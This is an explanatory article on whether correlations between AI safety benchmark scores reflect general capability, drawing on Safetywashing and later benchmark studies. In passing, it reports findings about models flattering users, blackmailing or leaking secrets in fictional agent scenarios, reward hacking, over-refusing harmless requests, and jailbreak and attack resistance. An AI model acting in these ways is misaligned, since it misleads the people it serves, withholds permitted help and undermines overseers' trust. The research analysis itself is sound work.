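# General capability as a confounder of apparent links between AI safety properties

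## Why two safety scores can rise together without affecting each other

General capability is the broad competence that lets an AI model do well on many kinds of task. More capable models may do better on several safety tests at once. Suppose that, across twenty language models, those that best resist attacks also answer questions most truthfully. This correlation could arise because resistance to attacks makes models more truthful, or because more capable models are simply better at both. In the second case, training a model only to resist attacks would not change how truthfully it answers.

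Both traits in the example are safety properties, which are traits people want a model to have for the sake of safety. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly on unusual inputs, including those an attacker has designed to make it fail. Truthfulness means avoiding false statements, including popular misconceptions. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Alignment, the loosest of these terms, is how well a model pursues the goals its operators intend. Two safety properties have a synergy when improving one causes the other to improve.

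Researchers measure such properties with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. To see whether scores on two benchmarks go together, they usually compute a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on one benchmark with their order on the other. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on robustness and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on truthfulness, the squared differences in rank add up to 4. Spearman's formula, 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n³ − n) for n models, then gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. This is a cross-model correlation, since each model supplies one data point. Nobody has changed any of the models, so we can't tell from the 0.8 alone what would happen to truthfulness if somebody made one of them more robust.

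### General capability as a single number

Capability benchmarks, which test skills such as mathematics and coding, correlate strongly with one another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so a model's rank in coding predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as a second mathematics test would. Epoch AI used ranks because scores level off as models approach a benchmark's maximum, which makes the relation between benchmarks nonlinear.

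Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models, and the choice of models matters a good deal. One benchmark in the collection, which measures the length of task a model can complete, includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, which different tests could more easily rank differently.

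In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people, whose scores on different mental tests correlate positively. He proposed one underlying variable, g, to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this idea to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. The counterpart of g is the general capability factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models' scores on capability benchmarks.

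The usual way to extract it is principal component analysis. An analyst draws up a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more merely because its scores spread more widely. Next comes a search for weights, one per benchmark, whose squares add up to 1. The analyst wants the set of weights for which the weighted sum of a model's results varies most from model to model. That weighted sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capability score:

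capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

where z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark, w₁ is that benchmark's weight, and k is the number of benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, computed capability scores in this way and then took the rank correlation between them and each safety benchmark, a figure they call the capabilities correlation.

The weights are the leading eigenvector of the benchmarks' correlation matrix. Dividing the matching eigenvalue by k, the number of benchmarks, gives the component's share of the total variance. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at exactly r, the eigenvalue would be 1 + (k − 1)r. With 12 benchmarks and r = 0.79, that comes to 9.69, or 81% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79 and found a first eigenvalue of 9.53, or 79.4%. A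 large first component is therefore much the same fact as a high average correlation, so it does not explain the correlation.

Principal component analysis in this form needs a complete table, which is often unavailable. Only 19 of the 39 models in Krakauer's data had results on all five core benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index can be calculated despite such gaps. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, using models tested on several of them to infer how hard each one is. An S-shaped curve for each benchmark relates capability to expected score, and each model with at least four results gets a position on a common scale. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index is meant to measure broad capability, as an IQ test is, so a specialised model can have a low index and still be very good in its own field. A developer can also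 push a model's index above its real capability by tuning the model to popular benchmarks.

### How stable the factor is

Krakauer's results suggest that the general factor weakened during 2024. On five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 77% among those released in the next six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers taking different approaches after a period when nearly all of them built larger versions of the same design. Each figure comes from only seven models, though, and Krakauer could not confirm a second factor in either period.

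A dominant factor still appears in larger samples from 2026. The factor analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models on 10 benchmarks and yielded one factor that explained 75% of the variance. Zhu's 79.4% comes from 96 model configurations on a leaderboard as of July 2026. The benchmarks differ between studies, so the gap between 92% and 79% is not good evidence of a trend.

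The factor is large partly because later models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will have high correlations almost regardless of what the benchmarks measure. When Krakauer subtracted the time trend from each benchmark, the first component's share for all 19 models fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in models' positions on the leading factor (R² = 0.505). Adjusting for date lowered that factor's estimated share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the true share may not have fallen.

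Model size can also make scores rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzes the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 difficult language tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's number of parameters predicts. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for scale.

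Researchers also disagree about whether one dimension is enough to describe capability. Zhu's criterion for the number of factors kept only one. Yet three factors predicted held-out benchmarks of economic tasks a little better than a single average score did, explaining 81% of the variation against 77%, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second component of borderline significance. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single scale with separate axes for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. The *ADELE technical blog* makes a more basic objection, that studies find one to three factors because their benchmarks cover too little of the range of possible tasks. This objection is reasonable because a component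 can only summarise the tests that go into it. A capability score captures most of what makes one model stronger than another, but removing it from two safety scores may leave some capability behind in both.

Krakauer also draws a distinction, familiar from research on human intelligence, between a statistical regularity and a cause. Scores can line up along one dimension without a single capacity inside the models producing them, because overlapping training data and the steady improvement of later models could produce the same pattern. In the diagrams that follow, "capability" is shorthand for whatever makes a model generally stronger, whether size, data, computing power or better training methods.

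### Three causal diagrams

An arrow means that changing the thing at its tail would change the thing at its head.

```
Common cause:    robustness ← capability → truthfulness
Chain:           robustness → capability → truthfulness
Direct effect:   robustness → truthfulness
```

In the common-cause diagram, capability is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. More capable models might be more robust because they spot tricks in prompts more often, and more truthful because they know more facts. In this diagram, if a developer raised robustness without changing capability, truthfulness would not change.

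In the chain, capability is a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. For example, training on a wide range of hostile inputs might improve a model's general grasp of language, which then helps it get facts right. In that case, the robustness training caused a real gain in truthfulness, which counts as an indirect synergy. The chain could just as well run from truthfulness through capability to robustness.

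If robustness directly affects truthfulness, making a model more robust makes it more truthful even when its capability stays the same. For instance, a model that has learned to resist manipulative prompts might be less likely to agree with a user's false claim. Several of these causal effects probably operate at once.

### Holding capability constant

The obvious next step is to compare models of equal capability. There are seldom enough of them, so researchers use a statistical substitute, the partial correlation: the correlation between two variables that remains after one statistically removes a third from both. In practice one predicts robustness from capability with a straight line, does the same for truthfulness, and correlates the two sets of errors. A short formula gives the same answer:

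partial correlation = (r − a·b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between the two safety scores, a is the correlation between robustness and capability, and b is the correlation between truthfulness and capability. The product a·b is the correlation the two scores would have if only capability connected them. The denominator rescales the difference r − a·b, because each score varies less once the effect of capability is removed. The formula also works for rank correlations, with ranks in place of scores.

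Suppose that robustness and truthfulness each correlate 0.8 with capability and 0.64 with each other. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so the partial correlation is also 0. The correlation of 0.64 is no more than one would expect from two scores that both follow capability. If the two scores correlate 0.75 with each other instead, the numerator is 0.11, the denominator is 0.36, and the partial correlation is about 0.31. If they correlate 0.5, the partial correlation is about −0.39. In that case the two properties still rise together across all models, but among models of equal capability, the more robust ones tend to be less truthful.

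With only twenty models, the usual approximation gives the remaining correlation of 0.31 a 95% interval of about −0.17 to 0.67, so the true value could be zero. Even with hundreds of models, a remaining correlation could come from a direct effect or from some skill that the capability score doesn't capture.

Robustness can affect truthfulness even when their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is 0, because both the common-cause diagram and the chain produce a 0. If every arrow has a strength of 0.8, a rise of one standard deviation at its tail causes a rise of 0.8 standard deviations at its head. The two safety scores then have a correlation of 0.64 and a partial correlation of 0 in both diagrams. But raising robustness by one standard deviation raises truthfulness by 0.64 standard deviations in the chain and leaves it unchanged under a common cause. Because the two diagrams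 produce the same three correlations, more data on those correlations can't distinguish them.

*Why controlling for a variable doesn't usually work* illustrates this old statistical problem with drinking, eating and weight. If eating more leads people both to drink more and to gain weight, cutting down on alcohol will not make them thinner. Cutting down will help if drinking is what leads people to eat more. In both cases alcohol and weight are associated, and the association vanishes after controlling for food. According to *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000), mediation and confounding are statistically identical, and researchers can tell them apart only on conceptual grounds. Cintron and Thoemmes, in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*, examine how this equivalence complicates causal claims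 in psychology, where researchers routinely fit three-variable mediation models.

For language models, the conceptual grounds have to come from knowledge of how developers build them. Much of a model's general knowledge comes from its initial training on large amounts of text, and developers usually train for safety properties afterwards. That order suggests that capability affects the safety properties rather than the reverse, but it is far from decisive because later training also raises capability. An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could train one copy of a model for robustness, leave another copy alone, and measure capability and truthfulness in both.

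Controlling for capability can also do harm. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* warns that an inappropriate control variable can leave an estimate more biased than no control at all, and says researchers should set out and defend a causal structure before choosing one. If two safety properties have a correlation of 0 with each other, but each feeds into the capability score and correlates 0.6 with it, the formula gives −0.36/0.64, or about −0.56. An analyst would then report a strong trade-off that does not exist. This could happen in practice, because one of the benchmarks in Zhu's set penalises hallucination, the confident invention of false facts, so a model would gain a higher capability score there by being more truthful.

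Krakauer removed the first component from the same five benchmarks that had defined it and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer took this as a sign that skills trade off against one another. But the component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's five results must sum to roughly zero, and that constraint alone pushes the average correlation to about −1/4. An analyst adjusting safety scores should therefore build the capability score from separate benchmarks, as Ren and colleagues did, and check that the safety property under study doesn't itself raise scores on any of them.

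## The view that many safety benchmarks mainly measure capability

On this view, many safety benchmarks mainly measure capability, so a correlation between scores on two of them is not evidence of a synergy between the safety properties they are meant to measure. The founding study, *Safetywashing* by Ren and colleagues, measured how closely scores on dozens of safety benchmarks track capability. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as an advance in safety. For example, a larger model usually scores higher on a truthfulness benchmark, so its developer can report a safety improvement without having done any safety work.

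### How the study measured the link

Ren and colleagues studied 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. All were open language models from 2023 and early 2024. They came from eight developers and ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters.

The study tested every model on twelve capability benchmarks. Eight are multiple-choice tests of logic, everyday reasoning, medicine, science and general knowledge, and the other four require the model to produce an answer, such as a solution to a maths problem. The capability score was the first principal component of the results, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models. Chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 (Qwen-1.5 0.5B, the smallest) to 4.85 (Mixtral 8x22B). A reader commenting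 on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the authors' summary of the study, asked why they had not just averaged the benchmarks. One of them replied that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models well, but that an average would probably lead to similar conclusions.

Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on the safety benchmarks. Before computing the capabilities correlations, they reversed scores where necessary so that higher meant safer. For attacks, this meant counting failed attempts instead of successful ones.

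As a separate check, they correlated each safety benchmark with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute does not depend on anyone's choice of capability benchmarks. When no figure was public, they estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For example, a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would come to 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations. They had figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. Among base models, compute and the capability score gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.965.

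### Which benchmarks follow capability

Ren and colleagues offer two yardsticks for judging the results. Mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests that are meant to measure similar things, correlate at 0.82. The twelve capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability is, in their view, hardly distinct from it, while they count anything below 0.40 as low. These are the main results for chat models:

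| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Better answers about long texts | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Fewer errors on questions written to fool older models | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | More often picking the true answer over a popular misconception | 0.81 | 0.83 |
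| MT-Bench | Better conversation, as graded by a language model | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Better answers to graduate-level science questions | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| AdvGLUE | Fewer errors on language tasks with altered wording | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Chatbot Arena | More votes from users comparing two answers | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Less difference in decisions about different groups | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Less preference for stereotyped sentences | 0.29 | 0.03 |
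| GCG | More resistance to computer-generated attack strings | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Human jailbreaks | More resistance to prompts people wrote to defeat refusals | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Less reliance on stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| TAP | More resistance to attacks that another model writes | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
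| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

The high correlations of QuALITY and GPQA with capability are easy to explain, because QuALITY is a reading test and GPQA is a science exam. They appear among safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors. TruthfulQA and ETHICS are better evidence for the view, because a capable model could still have held many misconceptions or judged moral questions poorly. Their correlations are also high among base models, at 0.70 each. Base models have not had the later training in which developers usually work on safety, so that work cannot fully explain why stronger models do better.

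Whether robustness correlates with capability depends on the kind of attack. AdvGLUE takes language tasks from an older benchmark, GLUE, and adds typing errors, synonyms and rearranged sentences chosen to cause mistakes in an earlier generation of models. The matching GLUE tasks had a capabilities correlation of 0.62 without the attacks and 0.66 with them. The attacks therefore did not separate robustness from ordinary skill, presumably because they only make the questions slightly harder for newer models. By contrast, stronger chat models were no better, or somewhat worse, at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse.

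Image classifiers show the same division. Ren and colleagues measured the classifiers' capability by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. This measure had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify, and −0.42 with resistance to an attack that makes small, calculated changes to the pixels. For calibration, the correlation depends on the metric. It was about 0.96 for the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, and 0.20 for a metric that isolates calibration error.

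WMDP is a special case because it is a capability test on which less knowledge counts as safer. It asks about biology, chemistry and computer security. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the capability that lets a model tutor students in chemistry can also help somebody do harm. Ren and colleagues do not regard WMDP as prone to safetywashing, since a developer cannot raise the safety score by training a stronger model. But capability predicts a model's rank on WMDP at least as well as its rank on TruthfulQA.

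They conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure capability. Psychologists call the underlying mistake the jangle fallacy, the belief that two measures must capture different things because they have different names.

### How much the thresholds and the sample can bear

The comparison with other capability benchmarks needs an adjustment. The 0.675 is a correlation between two single benchmarks, whereas a capabilities correlation compares one benchmark with a composite of twelve, in which the peculiarities of each partly cancel out. If every pair of capability benchmarks correlated at 0.675, a thirteenth benchmark of the same kind would correlate with the average of the other twelve at

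0.675 / √((1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12) ≈ 0.81

QuALITY, ETHICS, ANLI and TruthfulQA reach this level, so they rank models as another capability benchmark would. MT-Bench and GPQA come close, while AdvGLUE and Chatbot Arena fall further short but meet the looser standard. Squaring the correlations shows that capability accounts for about 66% of the variance in models' ranks on TruthfulQA and 39% on Chatbot Arena. Ren and colleagues write in their published abstract that the capability component largely explains performance on many safety benchmarks. That description therefore fits TruthfulQA better than Chatbot Arena.

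The threshold for a low correlation works badly with negative numbers. Ren and colleagues describe MACHIAVELLI's correlation with capability of −0.50, and even sycophancy's of −0.67, as low. What matters for safetywashing is whether a stronger model gets a better score, and on these benchmarks it does not. But the scores are still related to capability, so an analyst checking whether capability is a confounder needs the size of the correlation as well as its sign.

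With 26 models, the usual approximation gives TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81 with capability a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.91. The link is beyond reasonable doubt, though its exact strength is uncertain. A correlation at the 0.40 threshold would have an interval from 0.01 to 0.68, or from almost nothing to the level of two capability benchmarks. For GCG the interval runs from −0.60 to 0.12, so the data do not show that stronger models resist this attack less. These intervals are probably too narrow because the approximation treats the models as independent, and eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

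Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that correlations from a small sample of models can mislead. They tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In an early set of seven models, those that more often recognised harmless records as harmless also carried out more of the harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. This apparent trade-off disappeared with 18 models, where the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew sets of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The correlation between recognising harmless records and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

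The results also depend on which models are tested, most of all for jailbreaks. *Safetywashing* reports a correlation of −0.79 between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks among base models, and −0.31 among chat models. Base models have never learned to refuse, so the stronger ones presumably produce the harmful text more competently. Wang and colleagues, who measured capability with MMLU and GPQA and used other jailbreaks, found a correlation of 0.08 among 21 models from 2024–25 and 0.34 in a larger set of 41, though the difference could be chance. So capability and resistance to jailbreaks are not negatively correlated in every set of language models.

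*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, which shares authors with *Safetywashing*, accepts this kind of limit. It notes in a footnote that TruthfulQA seemed to follow scale less closely in weaker models, and considers it reasonable to expect the same change for sycophancy. In the discussion, one of the shared authors added that the correlations do not establish causation and need not persist in stronger models or in models with new safety techniques.

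Another reader pointed out that a correlation does not show how much a score moves. Suppose that every model scores between 70% and 72% on some benchmark, with more capable models always scoring higher. The benchmark's capabilities correlation would be 1, but no developer could advertise a gain of two percentage points as a breakthrough. A good safety method might still raise the score by twenty points. The author who replied agreed that such a benchmark would be less open to safetywashing. This objection does not apply to TruthfulQA, because its scores rise steeply with capability.

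### Moral knowledge and behavioural tendency

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that benchmarks of ethical knowledge tend to measure capability and that benchmarks of behavioural tendency may not. This is plausible because a more capable model knows more about morality, as it does about chemistry, without necessarily acting on that moral knowledge.

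Some of their other results fit this distinction. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick the true answer, the capabilities correlation is 0.81. When chat models write their own answers and a judge scores them only for truth, the correlation drops to 0.33. But a model can avoid falsehood by saying "I have no comment", and when the score also rewards informative answers, the correlation rises to 0.73. On RuLES, which tests whether models follow simple rules, the correlation is 0.42 in straightforward cases and 0.16 when a user tries to trick the model into breaking the rules.

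Other results fit the distinction between knowledge and tendencies less well. All parts of ETHICS test knowledge, yet their correlations with capability range from 0.39 for duties to 0.75 for judgements of well-being. HaluEval also tests knowledge, by asking models to spot invented facts, and its correlation is 0.89 for dialogues but 0.18 for answers to questions. Sycophancy is a tendency, but its correlation with capability is −0.67, which is stronger than Chatbot Arena's, and the figure for base models is almost identical. Wang and colleagues studied another tendency, whether models resort to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. More capable models tended to behave worse among the first 21 they tested (−0.44), but the link was weaker among 40 (−0.16).

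The distinction is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a benchmark depends on capability, and Ren and colleagues advise measuring this for each benchmark. But it does explain why moral knowledge can't be used as a proxy for moral behaviour. As capability rises across the chat models they tested, ETHICS scores improve while sycophancy gets worse.

### From single benchmarks to pairs

*Safetywashing* correlates each safety benchmark with capability. It does not correlate the safety benchmarks with one another. To conclude that apparent synergies between safety properties are spurious, one has to take a further step. The product a·b from the partial correlation formula gives the correlation to expect between two benchmarks from capability alone:

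| Pair of benchmarks | Product | Correlation expected from capability alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA and ETHICS | 0.812 × 0.822 | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA and GCG resistance | 0.812 × (−0.284) | −0.23 |
| TruthfulQA and avoiding sycophancy | 0.812 × (−0.668) | −0.54 |
| Avoiding sycophancy and lacking biological-weapons knowledge | (−0.668) × (−0.875) | 0.58 |

Capability alone would produce the 0.67 correlation between TruthfulQA and ETHICS, even if honesty and moral understanding did not support each other. Capability can also make two safety properties appear to support each other when both get worse as models improve. More capable models know more about weapons and flatter users more, so their safety scores on these two properties fall together.

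Capability can also make two safety properties look like a trade-off. Based on capability alone, we would expect the more truthful models in this sample to be slightly worse at resisting GCG. If truthfulness and robustness to such attacks in fact rose together among these models, capability could not be the reason. The sign of this prediction depends on the sample. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, and with that figure the product would be 0.812 × 0.34 = 0.28.

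The actual correlations could be far from these products. If two benchmarks have capabilities correlations a and b, the correlation between them can be anywhere from ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) to ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). This range is 0.34 to 1.00 for TruthfulQA and ETHICS, and −0.79 to 0.33 for TruthfulQA and GCG resistance. The results in *Safetywashing* are compatible with a correlation of 0.9 between TruthfulQA and ETHICS, which would leave a good deal that capability doesn't explain, and with one of 0.4, which would point to a trade-off between the two at equal capability.

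At least one link between safety scores remains after adjusting for capability. Wang and colleagues compared how little of a set of harmful tasks each model completed as an agent with how well it resisted jailbreaks in conversation. After they controlled for MMLU and GPQA, the correlation among 19 models was 0.72, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled by developer. But both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation looks more like one safety property measured twice than a synergy between two.

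### Safety benchmarks compared with one another

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) report many of the pairwise comparisons missing from *Safetywashing*. They ran 53 chat models, from small open ones to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash, on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored barely higher than the median model, and four on which scores depended too much on whether a model followed the required answer format. They labelled each of the remaining 48 with the concept it is meant to measure. The labels covered four capability concepts, including reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour.

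If the labels are accurate, two benchmarks with the same label should rank models more similarly than two with different labels. Apart from summarisation, labels made almost no difference among capability benchmarks. A reasoning benchmark agreed with a knowledge benchmark about as well as with another reasoning benchmark, as expected if a general factor dominates. The average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower than between capability benchmarks with the same label. Pairs of refusal, safety-detection or bias benchmarks often had correlations near or below zero.

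Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, as the capability view predicts. In one summary, however, the average correlation of these four groups with capability benchmarks, ignoring sign, was only 0.04 higher than their average correlation with other safety concepts. The difference was 0.04 among models released before October 2024 and 0.06 among later ones, so old, weak models do not explain the pattern. Privacy and unsafe behaviour had strong negative correlations with capability. The unsafe-behaviour group includes WMDP and sycophancy, which Ren and colleagues had found to worsen with capability.

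A second test looks at answers to individual questions. Desai and colleagues used a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the ability θ of the test-taker and the difficulty b of the question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

They fitted this twice for each pair of benchmarks, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid a fifth of the answers and checked how well each version predicted them. They measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the second ability doesn't improve the predictions, the two benchmarks may well measure the same thing.

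Using separate abilities instead of a single one raised the AUC by only 0.012 for pairs of benchmarks with the same capability label, and by 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label. The gain was also 0.012 for an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark, and it was 0.016 for unsafe behaviour paired with capability, after the scores were reversed to allow for the negative link. A single ability thus describes a model's answers on ethics and mathematics together about as well as its answers on two capability tests. This is better evidence for the capability view than the difference of 0.04, at least for ethics.

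The pattern was different for refusal and over-refusal. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Desai and colleagues scored it so that a higher score meant fewer such refusals. The two kinds of benchmark had an average correlation of −0.42, and modelling separate abilities for them instead of one raised the AUC by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. These benchmarks reflect a choice between caution and permissiveness that a single scale of ability could not describe.

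The two methods disagree about some pairs. CALM, a bias benchmark, has a correlation of 0.57 with a reasoning test in which models match records that refer to the same thing. Yet assuming separate abilities improves the prediction for this pair by 0.063. Models can therefore rank similarly on two benchmarks while their answers to individual questions follow different patterns. The correlations in *Safetywashing* depend only on how models rank, so some of the benchmarks it groups with capability may measure something distinct.

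Refusals can also distort a knowledge test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and Desai and colleagues counted every refusal as a wrong answer, so the model's score understated its knowledge of dangerous biology. Such refusals would weaken the link between WMDP scores and capability even if stronger models still knew more about weapons.

Desai and colleagues did not remove the general capability factor from their correlations, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Weak agreement between safety benchmarks that share a label also does not prove that the benchmarks are bad, because a label such as fairness may cover several largely unrelated traits.

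### A bias benchmark that behaves like a reasoning test

BBQ illustrates how a benchmark labeled as a test of social bias can measure reasoning ability instead. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may simply reason badly.

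Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ accuracy is more closely related to reasoning than to bias. They took its average absolute correlation with the reasoning benchmarks and subtracted its average absolute correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), which means that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks. The same test on another bias benchmark, the fairness part of DecodingTrust, gave a difference of 0.14 in favour of knowledge over bias. In that benchmark, models guess from personal details whether somebody earns more than $50,000, and the score depends on how their guesses differ between groups. A model that knows more about actual inequality may score worse, and the scores do correlate negatively with knowledge. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark used as a control, was much more closely related to over-refusal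 than to any of the three capability concepts they tried.

The BBQ score in this test averages results on questions that the text answers and questions that it leaves open. Ren and colleagues had found a capabilities correlation of 0.77 for the first kind and −0.37 for the second. The first kind amounts to reading comprehension, so it may be the main reason why BBQ accuracy resembles reasoning.

The label matters because developers still report BBQ accuracy as evidence about bias. BBQ was the only bias benchmark in the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. If BBQ accuracy mostly reflects reasoning ability, the next release would probably score higher even if nobody had worked on bias.

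### Score format as another source of correlation

Scores on two benchmarks can also correlate because the benchmarks use similar question formats and scoring methods. Desai and colleagues show this most clearly with bias benchmarks that cover both gender and race. Scores on BBQ's gender questions correlate far better with scores on its race questions than with scores on another benchmark's gender questions. If gender bias were a stable trait of a model, the two sets of gender scores should agree. On average, the correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

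They then compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks in three formats: multiple choice, free text that must match a reference answer, and free text judged by another language model. They used a regression to estimate how much a shared concept and a shared format each add to the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between model-judged benchmarks and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. The choice of judge does not seem to explain this, since the result hardly changed when they re-marked four benchmarks with a different model.

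The second regression is weaker evidence than it looks. Every benchmark in the comparison that uses a model as judge is a refusal test, and the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench is the only refusal test that doesn't use one. Dividing the benchmarks by judge is therefore almost the same as dividing them into refusal tests and the rest, which leaves little for the concept to explain. The multiple-choice version of SG-Bench does group with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the other refusal tests, which supports the role of format, but it is only one case.

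Test format may also explain part of the pattern in *Safetywashing*. TruthfulQA, GPQA and QuALITY are multiple-choice tests, as are eight of the twelve benchmarks used to compute the capability score, whereas the jailbreak tests use free-text responses. The check against training compute does not rule this out, because more compute could also make a model better at the multiple-choice format itself. But MT-Bench uses open conversation and still has a capabilities correlation of 0.79, so a shared format can't be the only reason safety scores rise with capability.

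## The view that capability itself brings real safety gains

TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81 with capability can also reflect a real gain in safety. Stronger models know more, so a person who asks one about a popular misconception is less likely to be misled. On this view, capability is part of what makes a model safe, because a model must understand a rule to follow it, know a fact to state it, and recognise an attack to resist it. An analyst who subtracts capability from safety scores therefore removes part of the effect being studied.

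OpenAI has long taken this position. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls it a "false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, and says the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. The company's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls for safety methods that work better as models improve. Its examples include AI-written critiques that help people notice flaws, and using o1's reasoning to improve o1's own alignment. OpenAI concedes that nobody has yet proved this approach would work for superintelligence.

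*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues most directly that models become more aligned on several measures as they become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. It lists dishonesty, attacks and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as unsolved. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues for optimism on the grounds that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them. For example, the models developers use to score other models' answers are often much smaller and easier to train than the models they score. But a model that can judge an outcome won't necessarily act on its judgement.

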